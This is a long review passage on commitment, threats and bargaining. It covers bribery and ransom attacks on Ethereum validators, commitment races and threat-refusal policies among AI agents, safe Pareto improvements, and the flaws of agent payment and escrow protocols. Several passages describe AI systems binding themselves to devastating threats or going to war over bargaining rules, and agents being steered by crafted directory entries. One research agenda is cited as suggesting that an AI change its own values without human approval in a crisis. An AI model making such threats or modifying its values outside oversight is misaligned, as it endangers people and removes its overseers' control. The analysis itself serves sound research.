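One contract lets a briber buy votes to replace a block. The briber must propose two blocks in a row, and enough validators must accept bribes, which would total less than 0.09 ether ($334). Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect this to be profitable, but bribes close to 0.09 ether would exceed the 0.071 ether that Mallory would gain on average. A successful threat is cheaper because Mallory gets her collateral back, while a briber has to pay every time.

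Another contract pays validators to leave the network, which raises the briber's share of the remaining stake. The largest staking group held 23.9 per cent. To reach 33 per cent, enough to threaten Ethereum's ability to keep confirming transactions, it would have to pay 9.23 ether to each of about 318,000 validators. This would cost roughly $13 billion, so only an attacker with a large outside motive would attempt it.

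#### Holding a validator to ransom

Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues study a more conventional kind of extortion in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023). A validator has a signing key, which must stay online, and a withdrawal key, which its owner can keep offline. A thief who steals only the signing key can't take the stake, but can use the key to break the network's rules in the validator's name. The network then destroys part of the stake, a punishment known as *slashing*.

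The thief threatens to get the validator slashed unless the owner pays. The owner would refuse if they expected the thief to take the money and cause the slashing anyway, so the thief also needs to make a credible promise. A smart contract can hold the ransom and release it to the thief only after the validator has safely left the network. The owner has to check the terms carefully, because the network can still slash a validator that is waiting to leave. Bhudia and colleagues find that paying is in the owner's interest if the ransom costs less than the slashing would.

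At the time of the study, slashing immediately destroyed at least 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ether for a standard validator. An Ethereum upgrade in May 2025 cut this minimum to 1/4096. Further penalties follow and can consume the entire stake if the network slashes a third of all validators at about the same time. The threat is now therefore much weaker against an isolated validator than against a large operator whose keys are all stolen together.

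None of these papers reports an attack on a live network. The bribery contracts are working code, but the auction attack, the popsicle attack and the ransom scheme exist only as mathematics. Bhudia and colleagues disclosed the ransom scheme to the Ethereum Foundation. Ordinary ransomware is common, but its threat is credible without a contract because the criminal controls the victim's files.

### Commitment tools for AI cooperation

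Many proposals for cooperation between AI systems rely on agents being able to bind themselves, for example by proving which program they are running or by signing a contract that pays others for helpful behaviour. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that these proposals will inherit the problems already found on blockchains. A *decentralised commitment device* is a tool for making binding promises that relies on cryptography and many independent computers instead of one trusted operator. Smart contracts are the main example.

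A mediator still has to collect the agents' promises and put them into effect, and it may have interests of its own. On a blockchain, block producers can see pending transactions and insert their own before or after them. An auctioneer who can read sealed bids can add a fake one to make the winner pay more. A mediator that knew what each AI agent had promised could exploit the agents in the same way.

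Sun and colleagues illustrate bribery with two drivers who follow a random traffic signal. If both obey it, each gets an average payoff of 4.33. A driver who always got "fast" while the other got "stop" would receive 7, and so would pay the mediator up to 2.67 per crossing to rig the signal. The other driver would receive 2 and couldn't prove from a single crossing that anyone had cheated, because an honest signal would sometimes give the same result.

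The agent that proposes the contract can also take nearly all the gains from cooperation, as the first popsicle vendor did. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents reached such outcomes. They expect agents to compete to be the leader, for instance by flooding the network so that the mediator never receives their rivals' commitments.

Most existing systems enforce promises by detecting and punishing violations. This fails when the gain from breaking a promise is much larger than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention an Ethereum incident in April 2023 in which this led to a $20 million loss. A cryptographic proof that an agent is running the promised program would be safer, but in 2023 such proofs made even small models 10 to 20 times slower to run. Such a proof also wouldn't stop an agent from binding itself to a threat, since carrying out the threat would be what the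 agent had promised to do.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from financial markets on blockchains, where simple trading programs already exploit one another for large sums. It doesn't measure how often more general AI agents would do the same. Sun and colleagues propose testing agents in these markets because the agents would face real opponents with real money at stake.

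## Races to commit and policies of refusing threats

A smart contract can make a threat credible, but an agent whose code others can read may not need one, because its own code can commit it to carrying out its threats. Its code can also commit it to refusing everyone else's threats. How well either policy works depends on what each side knows when it commits.

### A threat game

Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can either do nothing or do damage that reduces the target's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by 1.

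If neither agent has bound itself, the target can work out by backward induction that the threatener would drop the matter after a refusal, since it would rather get 0 than lose 1. The target therefore refuses. But if the target learns that the threatener has bound itself to punish a refusal, it gives in, because it would rather lose 4 than 10. If the target visibly binds itself to refuse before the threatener does anything, the threatener can gain nothing from a threat and would lose 1 by carrying it out, so it makes none. If each binds itself before learning of the other's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener does the damage.

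| Who has bound itself | What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The target refuses and the threatener gives up | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener, and the target knows | The target pays | +4 | −4 |
| The target, and the threatener knows | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, in ignorance of each other | The threatener does the damage | −1 | −10 |

A threatener that can't tell which targets have committed to refusing may still make threats. It gains 4 from each target that pays and loses 1 on each target that refuses, so threatening everyone is profitable unless at least 80 per cent of targets refuse.

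A target's commitment to refuse helps only if threateners check for it before committing to their threats. Suppose the target loses 4 by paying and 10 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. If every threatener commits without checking, the target does better by paying. Refusing has the lower expected loss once more than 60 per cent of threateners check first and leave committed targets alone.

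### Why agents might hurry to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and "cowards" because they usually give in to any credible threat they learn of. Each therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. Clock time matters less than knowledge, since a commitment made on Monday has no effect on an agent that binds itself on Tuesday without having heard of it.

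Agents that hurry to commit risk doing so while they still know very little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining rule would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they go to war over this difference.

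The rules can produce quite different splits. Suppose A and B have to share 10 hours on a machine. Every hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but B has only 5 hours of work. Under the Nash rule, each gets 5 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6 hours 40 minutes for A and 3 hours 20 minutes for B. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, their requests total 11 hours 40 minutes, and each sees the other's request as bullying.

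Kokotajlo argues that even an agent that will become sensible may not see this coming in time, because the pressure to commit early applies before it has become sensible. Kokotajlo also argues that AIs may not share people's reluctance to make devastating threats, because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, could prove more easily that it had done so, and might care less about its reputation. The post does not claim that the problem is certainly large.

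### Can capable agents avoid the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have no reason to hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment. It can avoid looking, think for as long as it likes, and then commit.

Two agents that do this could still claim incompatible shares, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Each agent claims a percentage of a pie. If the other agent takes more than this claim leaves over, the first agent destroys the excess, plus half a point more of the other's share for each point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51 per cent, each ends up with 47. If both claim 60, each gets only 20, and if both claim two-thirds, nothing is left. Losses stay small only if the agents guess each other's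 claims quite accurately.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent meets a completely stubborn opponent that became stubborn without knowing how the agent would respond. The agent gains by yielding, and its yielding can't have encouraged the stubbornness. But if agents reason this way, an agent can win by becoming stubborn before it learns how others will respond, so agents again have a reason to race to commit.

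A commenter answered that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn. If stubbornness benefits agents, more of them will choose it and hide their reasons, so others will learn to suspect every stubborn opponent. The author thought this explanation might be better than the original, but was less sure that it worked.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains why even agents that can make sophisticated conditional commitments might clash. Suppose Alice registers her bargaining program on a server, where Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Alice has a reason to make her program demand more if Bob reads it, because reading it suggests that he plans to adapt his program to hers.

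For instance, with 10 to divide, her program might demand 6 if he looks, which leaves him with a guaranteed 4. If he commits to demanding 5 without looking, he gets 5 if their demands are compatible and nothing if they clash. He expects to do better by not looking if he thinks the chance of a clash is below 20 per cent. If he also lost 10 in a clash, he would accept a risk of up to about 7 per cent.

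Bob could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, but Alice could then program hers to demand more from such programs. DiGiovanni doubts that Alice and Bob can rely on reaching compatible demands by reasoning in the same way, since agents with the same theory of rational choice may still have different evidence or different models of the situation.

Some theorists favour "updateless" agents, which follow the plan they would have chosen before learning anything about their present situation. Such an agent can refuse a threat without a contract. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that updatelessness helps an agent plan for more contingencies, but argues that it doesn't remove the incentive to keep its demands independent of the other side's. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid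 catastrophic conflict in most cases.

As a compromise, agents in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) can bind themselves to a few constraints early and choose the rest of their program after thinking more. An agent can also close its channel for learning about the other side's commitments until it is ready, which shows the other side that an early demand won't influence it. Closing the channel is risky because the other agent may do the same.

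### Telling a threat from hard bargaining

A policy of refusing threats requires a way to recognise them. The test for extortion described earlier depends on the baseline, meaning what counts as the normal course of events.

In the example of the buyer and two suppliers, suppose C holds out for 95 after A has paid B 40. Agreeing would leave A at −35. If the baseline is a world without C, A would be at −40, so paying leaves A 5 better off and C is only bargaining hard. If the baseline is a sale at C's usual price of 35, A would be at +25. Paying 95 then leaves A 60 worse off, and C would lose its usual profit of 5 by walking away, so the same demand counts as extortion.

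Suppose C also stores A's data and threatens to delete it unless A and C agree on a price. The deletion would cost A 20 and gain C nothing. It counts as a threat on either baseline, because A would have kept its data in both. If the threat is credible, the deal is worth 120 to A instead of 100, and an equal split raises C's price from 65 to 75. A can still make a deal without paying for the threat, by offering 65 and refusing the other 10 as ransom. But A has to work out what the price would have been without the threat, and C has a strong incentive to dispute the answer.

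A threatener can also try to shift the baseline. C could raise its list price before A arrives, and a stranger could start flooding A's servers with junk requests and then offer to stop for a fee. But if A sets a very strict baseline, such as treating any price above 35 as a threat, it will lose worthwhile jobs whenever a supplier's actual costs are above 35. DiGiovanni warns against relying on labels such as "exploitation" and recommends working out which commitments an agent would expect to have good consequences.

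Even a correct policy of refusing threats can end badly. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined being enslaved on an island by someone who threatens to blow up the island and always carries out threats. Parfit escapes by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. His captor then briefly forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and both die. He concluded that it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it in that moment.

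### Refusing some of the time

An agent that refuses every unfair demand responds the same way to a demand slightly above the fair share as to a demand for nearly everything. It can instead refuse at random and be more likely to refuse larger demands. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and 5 each is fair. If one demands 8, the other accepts with a probability just under 5/8. The demander then expects slightly less than 8 × 5/8 = 5, so it does better by asking for 5. For any demand *d* above 5, the acceptance probability is just under 5/*d*.

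| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average | Other agent's average | Average loss from failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

An agent facing a demand for 8 would get 2 by accepting, so the policy lowers its average payoff by 0.75. The agent takes this loss to deter such demands, which works only if the demander knows the policy in advance and believes the agent will follow it. In the threat game, a target could similarly give in up to one time in five without making threats profitable.

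The policy can make deals fail when the parties honestly disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over the machine, A asks for 6 hours 40 minutes and B thinks A's fair share is 5 hours, so B accepts with a probability just under 3/4. If B makes the proposal instead and asks for 5 hours, A thinks B deserves only 3 hours 20 minutes and accepts with a probability just under 2/3. The deal therefore fails slightly more than a quarter of the time in the first case and slightly more than a third in the second. This is still better than certain conflict, but neither agent has an obvious reason to give way, since each believes the other is asking for too much.

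### Commitments that depend on each other

Agents can also make their commitments conditional on one another. Suppose two agents are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each can help the other, lowering its own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 3. Both gain 2 if both help, but each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. If each could promise to help only if the other had made a matching promise, both could safely help.

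Such promises can be circular. If two agents each promise to help if the other does, they keep their promises whether both help or neither does. If each agent's program runs the other's to find out whether it will help, the two programs call each other forever. A threshold pledge avoids this problem because an organiser counts the pledges.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution called *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One possible program helps only if the other program's text is identical to its own. If both players submit it, both help, and a player who switches to a different program loses the other's help. However, two programs that do the same thing will fail to cooperate if one contains an extra comment.

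In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program. It helps unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies what it does. If both players use this program and the probability is 5 per cent, the chain of programs running each other ends after about 20 runs on average, and both help.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues avoided circularity by giving players a fixed set of commitment devices, each with a defined response to every device the other player might choose. Under their *commitment folk theorem* for two-player games, conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee by itself.

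This includes bad outcomes. In the threat game, the target can limit its loss to 4 by paying, so the theorem allows both an equilibrium in which it pays and one in which the threatener leaves it alone. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the players still have to settle on one outcome, which may require agreeing on what would have happened without a deal.

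### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that everyone does at least as well as they would have in the original, however they would have played it. The parties therefore don't have to agree on who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for games in which people let representatives play for them.

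Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this in the original game because swerving is always better. Instead of playing directly, both write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together. They have bound themselves in advance to act on the result, with these payoffs (player 1 first):

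| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Unless both write "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over part of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves wouldn't always be an improvement, because a player who was sure to get 5 would get only 3 on average from the toss.

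The argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, and it requires binding promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game, including promises not to use certain actions. In the 2026 paper's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger.

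#### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A *surrogate goal* gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. In the threat game, the target could hand its decisions to a successor program that gives deleting a worthless file the same weight as the real damage. If deleting the file lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.9, while doing the real damage lowers it by 1, the threatener will prefer to threaten the file. When both sides have bound themselves, the threatener then deletes the file, and the target's loss, measured by its original goals, is 0 instead of 10.

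The threatener must be able to verify that the successor gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats of real damage. If the successor gives in less often to threats against the file, the threatener will go back to threatening real damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, notes in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't care about the file could set the successor's demands too high.

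With *simulated conflict*, agents that fail to agree accept the result of a simulated fight instead of having a real one. Suppose two agents each demand 6 out of 10. A real fight would destroy 4 and give the winner the remaining 6, so with even odds each agent expects 3. If they simulate the fight and the winner takes all 10, each expects 5.

Both sides have to accept the simulation's result and bargain as if failing to agree would still lead to a real fight. An agent offered 4 would accept if the alternative was worth 3 but refuse if it was worth 5. Without the second commitment, making conflict less harmful could lead to higher demands and more frequent clashes.

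#### Conditions that remain open

An agent will therefore want to know that joining such a scheme won't make the other side demand more. The Center's agenda describes two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 per cent in either case, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known its counterpart would not join, meets only participation independence. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

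The agenda lists several other open questions about when agents would choose to join:

- *Timing.* Existing proofs assume that agents commit independently of each other. An agent that announces its commitment first might change what the others choose.
- *Beliefs.* The proofs also assume that an agent doesn't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.
- *Verification.* Each agent must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem if it is enough to verify that the successor has the new goal.
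- *Selection.* Agents may insist on different schemes, such as two simulations that favour different sides, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* partially answers the selection problem. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, it constructs strategies that agents have individual reasons to adopt and that leave neither agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the original game of Chicken without the option to concede, these strategies would guarantee each player a payoff of at least 1 instead of risking −9.

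The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these out. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis when it couldn't reach a human. In its agenda, the Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that situation.

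## Payment and escrow protocols for AI agents

The payment systems that agents use today are much simpler than surrogate goals or simulated conflict. The most common one lets an agent pay a stranger's program a few cents for a single request. Others, mostly new or only proposed, hold a larger sum until somebody confirms that the work is done. All of these systems still require one side to act before the other.

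### Buying a forecast with x402

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It takes its name from the web's long-unused code for "Payment Required". Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs 1 cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives the order of events:

1. The agent asks for the forecast, and the seller's server replies with a price.
2. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again.
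3. A *facilitator*, a service that deals with the ledger on the seller's behalf, checks the payment.
4. The server prepares the forecast.
5. The facilitator settles the payment, which moves the money on the ledger.
6. The server sends the forecast.

The signed payment states who pays whom, how much, and during what period. In the example in *x402 Specification v2*, that period is 65 seconds. The payment also contains a single-use number, so the ledger will accept it only once. The facilitator can't redirect the money and, according to the network company Cloudflare, never holds it. But nothing locks the money, and the check in step 3 shows only that the agent has enough at that moment.

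The server therefore risks doing the work in step 4 without being paid, and the agent risks not getting the forecast after paying in step 5. Neither risk matters much for 1 cent, and most x402 payments are tiny. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on the Base ledger by the third quarter of 2026, over 87 per cent of them for less than 10 cents.

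*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts 198.9 million payments on three ledgers, worth about $52.7 million in total, or 26 cents each on average. It finds that most of the volume does not come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce, so the totals are a poor measure of how much agents buy from one another.

### How x402 payments go wrong

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, made more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 set-ups, on local ledgers and a public test network. They also examined three open-source libraries and four live services, and found 11 vulnerabilities.

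| Failure | Who loses | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Service without payment, because the seller delivers before the payment is final | Seller | Up to 5.18% of requests with an honest facilitator, 100% with a dishonest one |
| Payment without service | Buyer | Shown on the test network |
| One payment used many times | Seller | 248 deliveries for one payment at a live service |
| Ordinary web software stores paid content and gives it to others | Seller | 100% leakage in a test of one common server program |
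| Misleading entries in a directory of sellers steer agents to a bad one | Buyer | One crafted entry drew 71.8% of choices, and five fake sellers together drew 60.2% |

The 5.18 per cent arises because the web responds at once, while a ledger takes time to make a payment final. Li and colleagues prove that if the facilitator is honest and the seller waits long enough, the risk falls to the chance that the ledger itself reverses the payment, but the buyer then has to wait too. The seller can prevent repeated use of a payment more easily, by recording each payment and the item it was for before delivering anything.

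Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, sort the flaws by who would have to fix them. Some come from the standard itself. For example, a buyer's signature covers the amount and the seller but not the item, so a payment for one item may obtain another at the same price unless the seller's software checks for this. Others come from the code libraries or from how a seller sets up its service. In tests on official libraries and one company's live service, up to 100 per cent of resources leaked.

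A seller of AI answers might charge by the length of the answer, although its model may do a lot of hidden "thinking" first. A buyer can then make the seller lose money by asking questions that require a lot of thinking but have short answers. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible output can be fair to honest buyers and also keep this loss bounded.

Ling and colleagues cite incident reports of the duplicate-use flaw from services in production. The other rates come from researchers' own tests, some on live services, so they show what an attacker could do, not how often attacks happen.

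None of this is extortion, because nobody has made a demand backed by a threat. Getting 248 deliveries for one payment is theft, and a technical fault may explain why a buyer pays and gets nothing. Hold-up becomes possible after step 5, when the seller has both the money and the forecast and could ask for a second payment. If another seller offers the same forecast for 1 cent, the first can't get more than 1 cent extra. But if the agent has paid 50 for a report, a replacement would cost another 50, and the delay would cost 30, the seller could demand up to 80. x402 is therefore reasonably safe for cheap, standard goods and much less safe for expensive or urgent ones.

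### Proving permission to spend

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a different problem, whether the agent had permission to buy. The user signs a *mandate* stating what the agent may spend. Suppose Alice signs one for a flight costing at most 300. Her agent finds a ticket for 280, shows the airline the mandate, and pays by a method that both accept.

CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* points out that the mandate proves that Alice gave permission, but not that she will get what she paid for. AP2 itself does not lock up the money or judge the work. If the airline takes the 280 and issues no ticket, Alice may be able to dispute a card payment, but she can't reverse a settled payment on a ledger. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described AP2 in early 2026 as a proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

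A spending limit also affects bargaining. If the airline knows that the agent can't pay more than 300 and can't reach Alice, asking for 350 only loses the sale, as with Schelling's bet on the house. But an airline that can read the limit has little reason to ask for less than 300, unless the agent can easily go to a competitor. Alice would do better to prove that her agent has permission for this particular price without revealing her maximum.

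### Escrow with an evaluator

Larger jobs need an escrow to hold the money while the work is under way. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents on Base, provides one through its Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). As Mao and colleagues describe it, two agents sign an agreement, and the escrow holds both the payment and the finished work. An *evaluator agent* then judges the work, and the escrow releases or returns the money accordingly.

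*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard based on this idea. Suppose Alice's agent orders a translation from Bob's agent for 100, and the work costs Bob 60.

1. Alice creates a job, naming an evaluator and an expiry date.
2. They agree on the price, and Alice deposits the 100. Until she does so, she can cancel alone.
3. Bob does the work and submits a reference to it, such as its hash.
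4. The evaluator approves the work, which pays Bob, or rejects it, which refunds Alice.
5. If there is no verdict by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund to Alice.

Alice's money is at risk first, but only temporarily. If Bob never starts, he loses nothing, and her 100 sits idle until the job expires or the evaluator rejects it. Unlike hedged swaps, the standard has no premium to compensate her for the delay. Once Bob has done the work, he has already spent his 60, and only the evaluator can get him paid.

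Bob also loses if the evaluator does nothing, because Alice gets her money back even though he has submitted the translation, which she may already have read. A rule that paid Bob by default would only move the risk to Alice. Bob can protect himself somewhat by insisting on a late expiry date and submitting early.

The standard lets Alice name herself as evaluator. She can then reject good work and take back her money, so Bob has no more protection than if he had worked on credit. She can also attach a *hook*, an extra program that runs before and after most steps. Crapis and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious hook can block valid actions until the job expires. They designed the standard so that a hook can't block the refund, which protects Alice, but Bob has to check the hook before he starts work.

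The reference code also gives power to an administrator, who can replace the program and change the fees. The program calculates fees only when the evaluator approves the job, so Bob could accept a job with a 2 per cent fee and finish it under a much higher one. A group that deploys the program can avoid this by fixing the fees for existing jobs and giving up the power to replace the program, but then nobody could repair a mistake in it.

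### What an evaluator can demand

When a buyer and a seller disagree about a delivery, an evaluator breaks the deadlock that would otherwise lead the escrow to burn their money. Goharshady's impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it covers only escrows without an arbiter. However, the evaluator alone decides a question worth 100 to the buyer and 100 to the seller.

Suppose the evaluator earns a fee of 2 out of the 100 when it approves a job, and nothing when it rejects one. After Bob finishes the translation, the evaluator tells him that it will approve only if he pays extra. Approval is worth 98 to Bob and 2 to the evaluator, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If they split the 100 equally, Bob pays the evaluator 48 and keeps 50. The translation cost him 60 to produce, so he ends up 10 worse off than if he had never taken the job.

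If the normal course of events is an honest verdict, the evaluator's threat to reject good work unless Bob pays is extortion in the strict sense, because carrying it out would harm Bob and cost the evaluator its fee. By backward induction, Bob could refuse to pay and expect the evaluator to approve the work anyway. But the evaluator would lose only 2 by rejecting it, and a reputation for carrying out its threats might be worth more. If Alice already has the translation, a rejection saves her the whole 100, so she could also offer the evaluator more than its fee to reject.

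The reference code pays the evaluator only for approvals, so an evaluator that carries out a threat to reject work loses a small fee, but it also has a reason to pass bad work. Paying the same fee for either verdict removes that bias, but then the evaluator loses no fee by carrying out the threat. A proportional fee is also inadequate for small jobs, since 2 per cent of a 50-cent job is too little to pay for any real check. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers of one evaluation service report switching from a proportional fee to a fixed one for this reason.

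The service's design also requires a deposit from each evaluator, although the test version with the fixed fee didn't. An evaluator that judged badly would lose its deposit, and a participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* notes that this loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. If an evaluator could collect a bribe of 98 and had a one-in-five chance of being caught for a bad verdict, the deposit would have to be about 500. But an evaluator with fifty such jobs open at once could sell all fifty verdicts for about 4,900 and still lose only one deposit, so the deposit has to grow with the total value of the open jobs.

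The same design picks evaluators at random, with a higher chance for larger deposits, which makes it harder for Alice to choose an ally. If her allies hold 10 per cent of all deposits, a single evaluator will be one of them in 10 per cent of jobs. With three evaluators and a majority vote, she controls the verdict in 2.8 per cent of jobs, but three evaluators cost more than one.

The draw should also take place after Alice deposits the money. She can cancel a job freely before then, so if the draw took place when she created the job, she could keep cancelling and creating new jobs until an ally was drawn, which would take ten attempts on average. The standard allows a later draw because the named evaluator can be a program that chooses a person or agent after the deposit. A late draw still doesn't stop Alice from bribing whoever is drawn.

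A simpler change, raised by a commenter on *ERC-8183*, is to let the client release the money itself. This would reduce the number of verdicts and be faster in the usual case where nobody objects. It would also help against extortion by the evaluator, because a satisfied Alice could pay Bob without the evaluator. The evaluator would then be needed only in disputes, like the arbiter in optimistic contract signing, but it would still have full power over Bob whenever Alice preferred to keep her money.

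Crapis and colleagues provide no appeal, and recommend reputation or deposits for valuable jobs. CryptoSlate concludes that whoever controls evaluation controls the marketplace. So far this is a prediction from the rules, and evaluators in the forum describe only small-scale activity. According to a post on *ERC-8183* (2026), one evaluator on a test network deposited 100 tokens in April 2026, scored a supplier 58, and rejected the job.

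### Bonds, challenges and juries

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a protocol that adds both a seller's deposit and a way to challenge bad work. It is one person's Internet-Draft from July 2026, a type of document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards.

PACT replaces bargaining over the price with an auction. Bob and his competitors each publish the hash of a bid, then reveal the bid after a deadline. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If Bob bids 80 and the others bid 100 and 130, he gets the job at 100, and he couldn't have gained by bidding more than his true cost. The auction removes most of the scope for persuasion and bluffing before the contract.

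A bidder can still decline to reveal its bid. If the one who bid 100 stays silent, the price Bob receives rises from 100 to 130, so he could pay that bidder up to 30 not to reveal. Sharma recognises that losing bidders may collude and expects deposits and eligibility rules to make collusion expensive, but the draft sets no penalty for keeping a bid hidden.

Both parties then sign the contract, Alice locks the 100 in escrow, and Bob posts a bond. When he delivers, the escrow normally pays him at once. A challenge window follows, during which anyone can try to prove that the work was bad. The contract fixes in advance what counts as proof:

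- *Repetition.* Someone runs the task again and gets a different result. This suits code and data processing.
- *Secure hardware.* The seller's chip certifies which program ran on which input, and a challenger shows that the certificate is invalid.
- *Mathematical proof.* The seller supplies a proof that a particular AI model produced the output. Sharma considers this practical only for models of up to about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.
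- *Jury.* Jurors who have put up deposits vote, and those on the losing side lose money.

Alice's translation would need a jury, because no calculation can establish whether it reads well. Jurors have a reason to vote the way they expect the others to. A juror who thinks the translation is bad but expects the majority to side with Bob loses money by voting honestly.

Bonds don't fully protect Alice. After a successful challenge, the escrow takes back any unspent payment and seizes Bob's bond. The challenger gets its costs and a small reward, and the rest goes to a neutral recipient. But if Bob posts a bond of 30, delivers rubbish and spends Alice's payment of 100 immediately, he still comes out 70 ahead. To prevent this, either the bond has to exceed the price, which requires Bob to have plenty of capital, or the escrow has to freeze his payment until the challenge window closes, which removes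 the benefit of early payment.

Outsiders may not bother to check either. If a check costs 1 and a successful challenge refunds that cost and pays a reward of 3, an outsider gains on average only when the chance of finding bad work is above one in four. Alice has a stronger reason to check her own order. A challenger must also put up a deposit, which is lost if the challenge fails. The deposit makes baseless threats against honest sellers expensive, but an honest buyer with little money may be unable to complain.

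PACT also covers subcontracting, which brings back hold-up. If Bob hires Carol for part of the work and she fails, her bond covers the loss first. If it isn't enough, Bob's bond is at risk too. Suppose Carol's bond is 10 and her fee is 20. She gives up at most 30 by walking away, but Bob could lose his payment of 100 and his own bond of 30. He has already signed with Alice, so he is in a weak position if Carol asks for more money. He can protect himself by requiring a larger bond from Carol or by keeping a replacement ready.

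### Tying the payment to execution

Evaluators and juries judge work after the seller has done it. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes making payment, execution and delivery a single atomic step. It criticises x402 for leaving both the seller and the buyer exposed.

A402 starts from a *payment channel*. Alice locks $100 on the ledger once. After each purchase, she and Bob sign a new division of the money, such as $90 for her and $10 for him, without using the ledger. Either can close the channel by submitting the latest division, and the other then has some time to submit a newer one if one exists. An ordinary channel makes payments fast and cheap, but it doesn't settle who goes first. If Alice signs the new division before Bob works, he can close the channel and deliver nothing. If Bob works first, she can refuse to sign.

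A402 combines two tools to prevent this. The first is an *adaptor signature*, an incomplete signature that becomes valid only when someone adds a secret number. Anyone who has seen both versions of the signature, incomplete and complete, can calculate the secret. If the same secret unlocks Bob's result, he can't collect the payment without giving Alice what she needs to read the result. An atomic swap uses a secret to connect two payments in much the same way.

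The second tool is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, so Alice can check that the file came from the program she asked for. Otherwise, Bob could lock a worthless file behind the secret. A hardware-protected *vault* manages the channel on Alice's behalf, and if it fails, the parties can recover their money through the ledger. In tests, a prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second, each taking about a third of a second.

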